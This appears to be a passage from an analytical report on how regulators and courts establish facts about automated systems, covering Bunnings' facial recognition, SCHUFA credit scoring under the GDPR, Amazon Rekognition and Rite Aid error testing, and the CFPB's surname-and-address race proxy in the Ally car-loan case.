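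A camera filmed each customer at the entrance, and the store's server took a face image from the video and computed a template. It held both in temporary memory (RAM) and compared the template with those in the database. If one matched, a small group of staff received an alert. If none matched, the server deleted the customer's data. This took an average of 4.17 milliseconds according to *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*, by the Australian law firm KWM, or 4.7 milliseconds according to *Bunnings use of facial recognition*, by another firm, Sparke Helmore.

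Under Australia's Privacy Act, an organisation collects personal information only if it does so "for inclusion in a record". Bunnings argued that a face which passes through memory for a few milliseconds does not go into any record. It also said it had designed the system to exclude people who did not match (Pointon Partners, *To Scan or Not to Scan*, 2026).

The Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, rejected this argument in her October 2024 determination. Kallenbach, Rychkova and Bellis (2024), in *Bunnings under the hammer for facial recognition breach*, conclude from her determination that how long the data is held is irrelevant. On 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal, which considered the case afresh, agreed with her on this point. It held that the Act sets no minimum time, that RAM counts as a record, and that what matters is the purpose of holding the data. Bunnings held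 each face to compare it, and could not have compared it otherwise. The Act's definition of a record includes an electronic device, so the tribunal did not have to stretch the definition far to include RAM.

In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted an argument close to the company's, in a case about police cameras that checked number plates against a wanted list. The court held that the police did not interfere with the rights of drivers whose plates they deleted immediately after finding no match. It reversed this position in 2018, reasoning that the police had deliberately checked those drivers too. The High Court, sitting in Cardiff, took a similar view of live facial recognition in 2019. It held that South Wales Police had processed the biometric data of everyone its cameras scanned, although the police deleted unmatched templates almost immediately.

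Bunnings also argued that a customer's face image was only a biometric "sample", and that only the template computed from it was biometric data, which Australian law protects more strictly than ordinary personal information. The tribunal followed the Australian Clearview ruling and held that not every photograph of a face is biometric information, but one that a company uses for automated identification is. Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC*, another law firm's briefing, stresses that computing a template from an image is itself a form of collection, so a company cannot avoid the law by keeping the template and discarding the image.

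The tribunal also upheld three of the Commissioner's other findings. Bunnings had not properly told customers that it was using facial recognition. A notice at the entrance said that video surveillance "may include facial recognition", and a privacy poster did not mention it. The company's privacy policy also left out facial recognition. Bunnings said that publishing the information would help offenders, but the tribunal thought that a warning might deter them. The company had also not formally assessed and documented the privacy risks before it began using the technology.

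But Bunnings won on the main issue of whether it could use the system without customers' consent. The Act allows this if the organisation reasonably believes it is necessary to take appropriate action against unlawful activity that affects its business. The Commissioner described that activity as all crime in the stores. Much of it involves first-time offenders, whom the system could not recognise, so on her description the system looked ineffective. Bunnings described the activity as repeat offending by people it already knew, and no other security measure could identify those people as they entered. The tribunal accepted Bunnings's description. It then asked whether the company's belief was reasonable, without deciding whether facial recognition was necessary.

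The tribunal also considered the size of the stores, their many entrances, and the axes and screwdrivers on the shelves. It counted the deletion of data within 4.17 milliseconds in the company's favour, because this reduced the intrusion on customers and the risk that somebody would steal or misuse the data. The Commissioner was right to reject the argument that rapid deletion meant there was no collection, but the speed of deletion still helped to show that the collection was proportionate.

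Squire Patton Boggs says the Commissioner "was right, but about things that are not controversial". This is fair on the signs and the risk assessment, but less so on collection, because the duties to customers depend on an organisation having collected their information. If Bunnings had won on collection, the Act would have protected only the few people who matched, and not the hundreds of thousands who did not. The Commissioner did not appeal, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, and her office has since revised its guidance for shops.

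### Writing down the steps

Both cases suggest that an official should describe each step in ordinary technical words before using the statute's word for it. The description should state what data exists at that step, how long it exists, and who controls it. For Bunnings, the description might begin like this:

| Step | Data that exists | For how long | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff add a suspected offender to the database | Still image and template | Until staff remove the entry; ask for the removal rule and the log | Bunnings |
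| A camera films a customer at the entrance | Video, and a face image taken from it | Face image: 4.17 milliseconds on average if nothing matches. Video: ask for the settings of the camera system | Bunnings |
| The store's server computes a template and compares it | The customer's template and the results of the comparison | 4.17 milliseconds on average if nothing matches | Bunnings, using a system from Hitachi; ask whether the supplier can connect to it |
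| The system reports a match | The matched image and the alert | Ask how long the alert records last | A small group of Bunnings staff |

The official should ask the company about any gaps in the table. For instance, some faces could stay in memory much longer than the average of 4.17 milliseconds, so the official should ask for the longest time and what happens when a server fails halfway through. The official should take the same care with the column on control. The First-tier Tribunal divided Clearview's work into building the database, which the company controlled alone, and running searches, which it controlled jointly with each client. That made it harder for Clearview to present the whole operation as its clients' business.

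An official can describe what a system does first, then apply the statute's term in a separate sentence. If the official writes that "Bunnings collects the faces of everyone who enters", Bunnings can reply that it deletes them. The official could write instead that the store's server holds an image and a template of each person's face in memory, for 4.17 milliseconds on average, and compares the template with those of several hundred enrolled people. The next sentence would say that this is collection, because the Act sets no minimum time and Bunnings holds the data in order to identify people. Bunnings could then dispute the second sentence only by arguing about the law.

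Authorities also need to check their own figures. The OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* wrongly gives the number of stores as 62 and dates the tribunal's February decision to March. Neither error affects the law, but a company trying to show that a regulator misunderstands its system will look for such mistakes.

The Clearview case shows the value of separating the facts about a system from the legal question of whether it monitors people. The two British tribunals disagreed on that question, yet the Upper Tribunal worked from the lower tribunal's account of the software and ordered that the lower tribunal's findings of fact should stand when the case goes back. The one exception was the finding that all of Clearview's clients "carry out criminal law enforcement and/or national security functions". Some of those clients were private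 contractors, and the lower tribunal had not specified what tasks they performed or on what terms they worked for a government. The Upper Tribunal therefore could not tell whether the contractors were exercising a state's authority or just selling it a service.

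## Credit scoring: whether the score is the decision

Clearview argued that any monitoring was done by its clients. Credit agencies similarly argue that they compute a score but the bank decides whether to lend. A dispute over this argument began in Germany in 2018 and concerns SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit agency. In 2021 a German court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice (CJEU), which ruled in 2023.

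### From records to a refusal

SCHUFA holds 943 million records on 67.9 million people and 6 million businesses, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. In simplified form, if 860 of 1,000 similar past borrowers repaid, a new applicant scores 86 per cent.

In July 2018 a woman whom the courts call OQ applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 EasyCredit loan. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96 per cent, meaning the odds that she would repay were about 6 to 1. TeamBank refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments by OQ and she had kept up her mortgage payments.

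The score came from a model used only for EasyCredit. It drew on TeamBank's own history of defaults and gave harsher results than SCHUFA's standard score for banks. OQ could therefore get a worse score at TeamBank than elsewhere, based on the same records.

A lender's cut-off depends on its own costs and prices. Suppose a bank earns €300 on a €5,000 loan if the customer repays and loses €3,000 if the customer defaults. It breaks even when 300 × p = 3,000 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of repayment, so it should refuse anyone below about 91 per cent. A bank that charges more and earns €600 breaks even at about 83 per cent. An applicant with an 85.96 per cent probability of repayment would get the more expensive loan but not the cheaper one.

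The bank's software typically combines the score with the income and debts the applicant reports. Staff who review borderline cases may ask for payslips, or approve someone the software would have refused. Banks differ in how many applicants they send to staff and how often staff overrule the software, and only each bank has records of its own practice.

### SCHUFA's objection and the authority that accepted it

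OQ asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which details it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Verwaltungsgericht Wiesbaden's *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing* (2021), the Dutch version of a German administrative court's order in the case, records that SCHUFA also denied recommending for or against any contract.

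The objection has some force. SCHUFA does not set the price of the loan or the cut-off, and the same score can lead to opposite results, as the example of the two banks shows. But SCHUFA calculated TeamBank's score with a model for that one product, so it supplied more than a general-purpose number. The sources differ on who classed OQ as a "significantly increased to high" risk. PPC Land attributes the label to TeamBank, while IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), which summarises the court's press release, attributes it to SCHUFA. If SCHUFA applied the label, it came close to making a recommendation.

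OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018. In June 2020 the commissioner refused to act, having found no sign that SCHUFA had broken section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which sets conditions for using credit scores, such as a scientifically recognised statistical method. He also accepted that SCHUFA could keep its weightings secret. OQ then had to sue the commissioner in the Wiesbaden court, and SCHUFA joined the case on the commissioner's side. The commissioner had adopted SCHUFA's account of who decides, whereas companies usually complain that an authority has misunderstood them.

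### What the Court of Justice decided

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Wiesbaden court asked the CJEU whether computing a score could be such a decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023), the CJEU held that it is such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer, continue or end a contract. The ruling went against both the company and the commissioner.

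The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges thought the word was broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, so it easily met the requirement for automated processing. The score affected people significantly because lenders usually refused loans to those with low scores.

The outcome depended on whether the judges treated the bank's refusal or the score as the decision. If the refusal is the decision, the bank can avoid Article 22 by having an employee genuinely review each application. If the score is the decision, the employee's review matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank relies on the score.

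The judges supported their reading by arguing that the alternative would leave a gap in protection. Article 15 entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score. The bank would have that duty but generally could not explain a calculation it had never seen. SCHUFA would also avoid the GDPR's other limits on automated decisions, even though its score largely settled the outcome.

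This is a good reason to make SCHUFA explain its scores, but it does not show that SCHUFA decides who gets a loan. Lawmakers could also close the gap by requiring banks to get an explanation from the agency and pass it on.

The case put both the secrecy and the legality of SCHUFA's scoring at risk. The GDPR prohibits automated decisions of this kind unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether section 31 was such a law. The Wiesbaden judges had already doubted that it was, because section 31 regulates how companies use scores but not how agencies calculate them.

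### How good was the evidence?

The Wiesbaden court found that lenders rely heavily on scores. The CJEU repeated this finding in one sentence, saying that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". It did not test the claim, because a national court that refers a question also supplies the facts. The Wiesbaden court's question already described a lender that relies strongly on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) rightly observes that this factual finding made the score a decision.

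The Verwaltungsgericht Wiesbaden gave no refusal rates in its order. It relied on the experience of data protection authorities, and it accepted that a bank may refuse someone with a good score for other reasons, such as a lack of collateral. The claim is plausible, and the judges limited it to consumer loans, but it was a general impression of the market that gave the CJEU no specific information about TeamBank.

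Even an exact refusal rate would not have shown that the score was decisive. People with low scores often have low incomes or large debts, and a bank might refuse them for those reasons. If a bank refuses 93 per cent of applicants with low scores and 90 per cent of otherwise similar applicants with higher scores, the score makes little difference. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, noted soon after the judgment that the court had left open when a score stops being decisive and how anybody could prove it.

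### A test at the cut-off

An authority can measure a lender's reliance on a score by comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off. The lender has the data, and Article 58 of the GDPR allows a data protection authority to demand it.

Suppose a bank has a cut-off of 90 per cent. The authority asks for the records of everybody who scored within half a percentage point of it, and gets these invented results:

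| Score | Applicants | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89.5 to just under 90 | 500 | 465 | 93% |
| 90 to 90.5 | 500 | 60 | 12% |

Somebody with a score of 89.9 per cent is almost as likely to repay as somebody with 90.1 per cent. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the score explains the 81-percentage-point gap in their refusal rates. With 500 people in each group, chance could move this figure by about 4 points either way.

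If we also assume that a higher score never causes a refusal, 12 per cent of applicants near the cut-off would be refused whether they scored just above or just below it, and 7 per cent would be approved either way. For the other 81 per cent, the result depends on which side of the cut-off they score. The CJEU did not say how large an effect has to be before a lender "draws strongly" on a score, but a bank with these figures could hardly describe the score as one factor among many.

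The authority should also ask how the 35 applicants with low scores got their loans. If staff reviewed all 500 and approved 35, human review rarely changed the outcome. If they reviewed only 40 and approved 35, human review usually changed the outcome, but few applicants received it.

The inference could be wrong if the groups differ in ways that matter, which is more likely when the bands are wide. An official can compare the groups' incomes, debts and loan sizes, then narrow the bands to see whether the gap remains. Applicants or brokers who know the cut-off may also find ways to get over it, such as closing a credit card before applying, so the people just above it may be better organised than those just below. An unusually large number of applicants just above the cut-off would be a warning sign. A sample of 500 from each band would hide this, so the official needs the records of everybody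 in both bands.

The bank may apply another rule at the same point, such as asking for payslips only from people who score below 90 per cent. Some of those people may be refused because they never send any. The score triggered the request, but the bank could fairly say that the missing payslips caused those refusals.

Many banks apply their cut-off to an internal score, and the agency's score is only one input to it. Sorting applicants by the agency's score may then show no sudden jump in approvals, even if that score matters a great deal. Sorting them by the internal score would measure the effect of that score, not the agency's. The official could instead ask the bank to rerun past applications through its software with only the agency's score changed, and count how many decisions change.

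The records may also leave people out. A comparison website may filter out people with low scores before they apply, and some applicants withdraw when they see a worse offer. Both would make the bank look less reliant on the score than it is. The test also measures the score's effect only near one lender's cut-off, so it does not show what happens to people with much lower scores, or how a phone company uses the same score. Finding out whether the score disadvantages particular groups, such as women or ethnic minorities, requires a different test.

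### What German courts ask people to prove

After the CJEU's ruling, people sued SCHUFA in courts across Germany. They generally had a refusal letter or two, and no access to the lender's records. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* shows how far courts disagreed about what they had to prove:

| Court | How it judged the lender's reliance on the score | Result |
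|---|---|---|
| Leipzig Regional Court, May 2024 | An abstract risk of decisive influence was enough | Ban on automated scoring of the claimant |
| Munich Higher Regional Court, February 2025 | Required specific proof that the score determined the decision | Claim failed |
| Bamberg Regional Court, March 2025 | Inferred it from the sale of scores and from banks' letters | Ban and €1,000 in damages |
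| Bayreuth Regional Court, April 2025 | Presumed it, but allowed SCHUFA to rebut the presumption | €3,000 in damages |
| Nuremberg Higher Regional Court, June 2025 | Required specific proof that the score determined the decision | Claim failed |

The higher courts were right that the CJEU had not declared every score decisive. They also pointed out that the law requires lenders to consider income and other circumstances, but a bank can do that and still refuse almost everybody below its cut-off. The approach in Bayreuth seems fairer to both sides. A claimant could start with a refusal letter, and SCHUFA, which has contracts with the lenders, was better placed to obtain evidence that the score had not been decisive.

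The Wiesbaden court returned to OQ's case on 19 November 2025, with better evidence than it had in 2021. TeamBank had told the data protection authority that it requested the SCHUFA score for every application and used it at several stages, but described it as one factor among many, alongside income and debts. The judges found this reliance strong enough. They reasoned that a lender would use a special model only if standard scores were not predictive enough for its purposes, so the special score must carry considerable weight.

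That inference is sensible but indirect, because requesting a score every time shows that the bank uses it but not how much it affects the bank's decisions. TeamBank's refusal rates on either side of its cut-off would have been far better evidence.

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, set aside judgments in favour of consumers in four similar cases, which must now go back to Dresden, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Nicolas (2026) explains in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that a person can demand details of the calculation if the company's decision about the contract depended decisively on the score. SCHUFA does not have to provide more information in these four cases for now. But René Hesse (2026) reports in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that the court also strengthened consumers' position on evidence.

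An authority can collect the refusal rates without waiting for a consumer to prove that the lender relied on the score. It can also publish its findings, which would help people who sue.

### What the company must explain, and who weighs its secrets

The CJEU ruled in an Austrian case on how much a person may learn about a score that counts as a decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was in fact good. A court in Vienna appointed an expert to advise on what the agency had to disclose, then referred the dispute to the CJEU.

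The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court* (27 February 2025) requires the agency to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form she can understand. The agency does not have to disclose the algorithm, and a complicated formula would not be a sufficient explanation. It may be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

For example, an agency might tell an applicant that her score would have been 91 per cent instead of 86 if she had not opened three new accounts that year. She still would not know whether the higher score would have got her the loan, because only the bank knows the cut-off. To check the explanation, an official should get the score calculation from the agency and the cut-off from the bank, then remove the three accounts in the agency's software and see whether the score rises to 91. CK, who was refused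 despite a good score, had reason to want such a check.

The ruling also changed who judges a claim of trade secrecy. If an agency believes an explanation would reveal its trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an in camera procedure, in which the authority or judges examine the material without showing it to the applicant. They can still side with the agency, but national law cannot exclude access in every case involving a trade secret. Within two weeks of the ruling, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about it.

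The Wiesbaden court applied these principles to OQ's case. SCHUFA must tell her which of her data it used, rank the items by their influence on the score, and explain how changes to them would alter it. It must also say whether data about her neighbourhood affected the score and why 85.96 per cent counted as a high risk. It may keep its formulas, its exact coefficients and the make-up of its comparison groups secret.

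The judges saw no good reason for SCHUFA to withhold more, partly because in April 2025 it had announced a fully transparent new score. This point is weaker than it looks, because a company that publishes a new model may still have a legitimate interest in protecting the old one, particularly while customers still use it. But the judges left the formulas protected, so SCHUFA lost little that a competitor could copy.

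The court ordered the Hesse commissioner to take action against SCHUFA but let him choose the means. It also allowed an appeal. By then more than seven years had passed since OQ's complaint.

### SCHUFA's new score and the law

SCHUFA launched its new score on 17 March 2026. The old system used more than 250 criteria for six industry scores, and slides by Blasek (2025) describe over 100 of the criteria as partly hard to explain. The new one gives points for twelve criteria and adds them up to a score between 100 and 999, so consumers can check the sum themselves. Having no payment defaults is worth up to 264 points, according to Expatica.

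The change removes much of the dispute over how the score is calculated, but not the dispute over how the bank decides. SCHUFA tells consumers that banks use "various data", including its score, when they check a customer's credit. That is true whether a bank gives the score 5 per cent of the weight or refuses everybody below 600 points. It is also easier for people to get just over a known cut-off when they can calculate their own score, so an official who runs the cut-off test on the new score should look harder for bunching just above it.

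SCHUFA also says that consumers and companies now see the same score, but this is true only for companies that have switched to the new one. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* (2026), about 25 per cent of the companies that had used the industry scores had switched, and SCHUFA expected about 50 per cent to have done so by the end of the year. The rest have until the end of 2028, partly because banks generally need their supervisor's approval. Until then, a person may look up the new score and still be refused on an old one. The new score replaces the six industry scores, but an official should ask whether special models such as TeamBank's will remain in use.

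Complaints have continued despite SCHUFA's openness about its scoring. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) analysed cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people reported that their scores had dropped sharply with the change of system, although their behaviour had not changed. The cases do not show how common this was, because people who seek advice are not typical, but they show that a person can follow the arithmetic and still not know why SCHUFA chose those points.

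German law on scoring has changed more slowly than the score itself. The government proposed a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act to authorise scoring explicitly, but the bill lapsed when the parliament's term ended. About two years after the CJEU's ruling, PayTechLaw reported that lawmakers were still working on such a rule. In 2026, the Bundestag, the German parliament, published questions that still asked the government which legal rules apply to credit scores and whether people can understand and check the scores.

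Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for human intervention when a lender has used automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. The lender must then explain the assessment, including the logic of the automated part, and review its decision if the consumer asks. This duty applies whether or not the score was decisive, so the consumer does not have to prove that it was. But the lender can explain the score properly only if the agency tells it how the score was produced. An authority that checks compliance should therefore ask to see what the agency has told the lender.

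## Testing for errors and bias when the company says the test is wrong

The cut-off test for lenders cannot show how often a system is wrong or whether it treats some groups worse than others. An authority that alleges errors or bias has to measure them, and the company may then object to the settings, the sample or how officials grouped people.

### Amazon and the match threshold

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, tested Rekognition, a face-matching service that Amazon rented to anyone and was marketing to the police. The ACLU built a database of 25,000 public arrest photos and searched it for every member of Congress, using Amazon's default settings. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition matched 28 members with photographs of other people (Snow 2018, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*).

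Amazon objected to the match threshold. The company considered Rekognition's default of 80 out of 100 suitable for general uses but not for public safety, for which it recommended 99, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*. Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon's cloud business, ran a similar test at 99 against more than 30 times as many faces and found no false matches among members of Congress. He added that customers almost always use the service to narrow down a list of candidates, as Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* reports.

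The ACLU replied that the threshold of 80 was Amazon's default, that Amazon never asked users what they wanted Rekognition for, and that Amazon's website showed the same threshold for verifying identity by face. Amazon's advice had also changed. Its first response recommended 95 for police, according to Techdirt's *Congress Members Want Answers*.

Amazon was right that a test at a threshold of 80 does not show how the software performs at 99. But a person's risk of being wrongly stopped depends on the threshold the police use, and in July 2018 neither side produced evidence of what that was. Six months later, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a Rekognition customer, told the news site Gizmodo that it did not use a threshold.

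The error rate in the ACLU's test depends on whether one counts people or comparisons. The software wrongly matched 28 of 535 members of Congress, or about 5 per cent. But it compared each member with 25,000 photographs, or 13.4 million comparisons in all, so it made about one false match per 480,000 comparisons. Both figures are correct, but the rate per person is more useful to somebody who walks past a police camera, while the rate per comparison lets an official predict how many false matches a longer or shorter list of faces would produce.

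Amazon's result of zero also needs a margin of error. If a test of n independent cases produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For 535 people, that is about one person in 180. A test that searches only for people who are not in the database also cannot measure how many wanted people the software would miss, so a threshold too high to match anyone would pass Amazon's test.

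People of colour made up about 20 per cent of Congress but nearly 40 per cent of the false matches, or about 11 of the 28. The software wrongly matched roughly 10 per cent of members of colour and 4 per cent of the others. This gap of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is probably real but could be close to zero or about 12 points.

Wood suggested that the arrest photos might have skewed the results. If a database contains a disproportionate number of Black faces, the software compares a Black member of Congress with more people who look similar, so false matches become more likely even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. This objection is relevant to whether the algorithm is biased, but much less relevant to who gets wrongly matched, because police forces search arrest photos too.

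### Official tests since then

Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition's face comparison in June 2020 and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Face recognition software has also improved greatly since 2018. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests algorithms that developers submit. In its 2025 results, the best algorithms missed fewer than 1 in 100 people when searching 12 million police photographs, at a threshold that produced a false match in 0.3 per cent of searches, or one per 4 billion comparisons. However, the photographs were much better than those from a typical shop camera.

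Even if the best algorithms get good results, a particular police force may not be using one of them. In December 2025 the British government published results from the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the algorithm that police used to search the Police National Database. At a low threshold, it returned a false match in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9 per cent.

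The Guardian reported that police chiefs had already raised the threshold to reduce this bias, but reversed the decision after forces complained about getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. The government said it had bought a replacement algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests.

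### How many false alerts a shop should expect

Suppose a shop has 5,000 visitors a day and a list of 1,000 faces. Its system makes 5 million comparisons a day. Staff get 5 false alerts a day if the system makes one false match per million comparisons, and 50 if it makes one per 100,000.

The first system gives no false alert for 99.9 per cent of visitors, so its seller can truthfully call it 99.9 per cent accurate in that sense. Whether staff can trust an alert depends on how many listed people actually visit. Suppose 10 do each day, and a stricter threshold finds fewer of them (the figures are invented):

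| False matches per comparison | False alerts a day | Listed visitors found, out of 10 | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| 1 in 1 million | 5 | 8 | 62% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.5 | 5 | 91% |

A low average can also hide a high rate for one group. If 500 of the 5,000 visitors belong to a group with one false match per 100,000 comparisons, and everyone else has one per million, the 500 account for 5 false alerts a day and the other 4,500 account for 4.5. The shop's overall false match rate is still below two per million.

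False alerts also increase in proportion to the length of the list. With 20,000 faces on it instead of 1,000, the shop with one false match per million comparisons would get 100 false alerts a day.

### Rite Aid

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters, with at least tens of thousands of people on its list. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued the company. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable measures to prevent harm, such as testing the software's accuracy before or after installing it, but did not accuse the company of exceeding a particular error rate.

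In its complaint, the FTC (2023) described how the system worked. Rite Aid chose the match threshold in consultation with its suppliers. An alert on an employee's phone showed the stored image, the new image and an instruction, usually to approach the person and ask them to leave. The alert generally did not include the similarity score, so staff could not tell a strong match from a borderline one. Many of the stored images were blurry or badly lit. In its contract, the first supplier disclaimed any responsibility for false identifications.

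The FTC could not calculate a false match rate because Rite Aid's staff had recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. Instead, it searched the company's records for alerts that were unlikely to be correct. One stored image produced more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country. In more than 2,000 cases, an alert came so soon after a distant store's alert for the same image that one person was unlikely to have caused both. An image that Bronx staff had added produced over 1,000 alerts, more than 99 per cent of them in or near Los Angeles.

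A company will find it hard to call a test that uses location data to find false alerts flawed, because the evidence comes from its own system at its own settings. But the method establishes only a minimum number of false alerts, because location data won't reveal the error when a store wrongly flags a local customer as a local shoplifter.

The evidence of racial bias was less direct. About 60 per cent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where white people were not the largest group, compared with about 20 per cent of all Rite Aid stores. These figures show who was more exposed to the system, but not whether it made more mistakes about them. The FTC alleged that alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low scores, and that low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false, but it gave no figures for either difference.

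In its news release, the FTC went further and said that the technology was more likely to produce false positives in those areas. This is a reasonable inference, but poor cameras or lighting could also lower the scores, and Rite Aid could have challenged it on that basis in court.

Rite Aid settled instead. It accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance but said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and that they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*. The complaint describes the 130 stores as a majority of those using the technology, so fewer than about 260 stores in a chain of more than 2,000 were using it at that point, which makes "limited" defensible. But the programme ran for eight years and, according to the FTC, had begun with a separate pilot in a few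 stores, so "pilot" is not a good description of it.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

An official can usually find out who was in a photograph, but an official looking for racial bias in loans often does not know any borrower's race. US law generally forbids lenders to ask, except for mortgages. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders, therefore used a proxy for race called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains the calculation.

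The Bureau starts with the surname. The US census lists 151,671 surnames and the racial breakdown of the people who have each one. It then adjusts those percentages for the borrower's address, using Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ the sum of P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′) over all groups r′

Here r is a racial or ethnic group, s the surname and g the area. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group's adults who live in the area. The Bureau normally uses a small census neighbourhood, but its worked example takes somebody called Smith who lives in California:

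| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of the group living in California | Product | Estimate for a Smith in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.00% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.61% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.37% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.54% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.65% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.83% |

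The products add up to 8.06 per cent, and 1.34 divided by 8.06 is 16.61 per cent, allowing for rounding. The probability that this Smith is Black falls from 22 to 17 per cent because relatively few Black Americans live in California.

The formula assumes that, within each group, people's surnames have nothing to do with where they live. If Black people called Jones were more likely than other Black people to live in a certain neighbourhood, the estimates there would be wrong.

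The Bureau counts Smith's loan as 0.72 of a white borrower's and 0.17 of a Black borrower's, rather than classifying Smith as white, and adds up the fractions over all the loans. This works for large numbers of loans, in the same way that an insurer can predict how many houses will burn down without knowing which.

To check the method, the Bureau applied it to 190,435 mortgage applicants who had reported their race:

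| Group | Reported | Estimated | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 157,856 | 151,832 | −4% |
| Black | 11,871 | 14,262 | +20% |
| Hispanic | 11,073 | 11,516 | +4% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8,646 | 9,567 | +11% |

The Bureau suggested that the overcounts arose because the census percentages describe the whole population, and mortgage applicants are whiter. If car-loan borrowers resemble the general population more closely, the errors for car loans may be smaller. Nobody could check this directly, because car lenders do not record race.

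### The case against Ally

Ally, one of the largest car lenders in the United States, buys loans that car dealers arrange. It quoted each dealer an interest rate based on the borrower's risk, and the dealer could charge the customer a higher rate and keep some or all of the difference, known as the markup. In December 2013 the CFPB and the Department of Justice announced that Ally would pay borrowers $80 million and pay an $18 million penalty. The agencies had concluded that more than 235,000 minority borrowers paid higher markups than similar white borrowers between April 2011 and December 2013.

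Black borrowers paid on average about 0.29 percentage points more in interest, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *Ally Settlement* (2014). On a five-year loan of $20,000 at 6 per cent, that adds about $160. No borrower would notice this without seeing other people's contracts, so the authorities relied on statistics.

The Department of Justice's *Consent Order* records that no court made findings of fact and that Ally neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Ally pointed out that dealers negotiated the rates with customers, much as SCHUFA argued that banks made the decisions. It also argued that a fair comparison must account for borrowers' creditworthiness, whether the car was new or used, and which dealer sold it. In a statement quoted in American Banker's *CFPB, DOJ Using Force to Change Auto Lending Industry*, Ally said its own analysis had found no measurable discrimination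 by dealers.

The American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade body, commissioned *Fair Lending* (Baines and Courchane, 2014), a study of the Bureau's methods. Baines and Courchane analysed 8.2 million car loan contracts from 2012 and 2013. They called BISG conceptually flawed and concluded that differences in markups largely disappeared once they corrected for errors in the proxy and for market conditions.

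The trade body publicised the study's finding that, in a test on mortgage borrowers whose race was known, a cut-off of 80 per cent probability correctly identified fewer than a quarter of the Black borrowers. The weakness was less severe in the Bureau's own mortgage data, where 4,630 of the 11,871 Black applicants, or 39 per cent, met the 80 per cent cut-off.

But the figure is evidence against using a cut-off, which the Bureau did not do. The Bureau added up the probabilities instead. It explained why, with similar figures, in a 2014 paper published two months before the study. A cut-off mostly fails by missing people who belong to the group. Of the applicants in the Bureau's data who were given a probability of being Black above 80 per cent, 89 per cent were Black.

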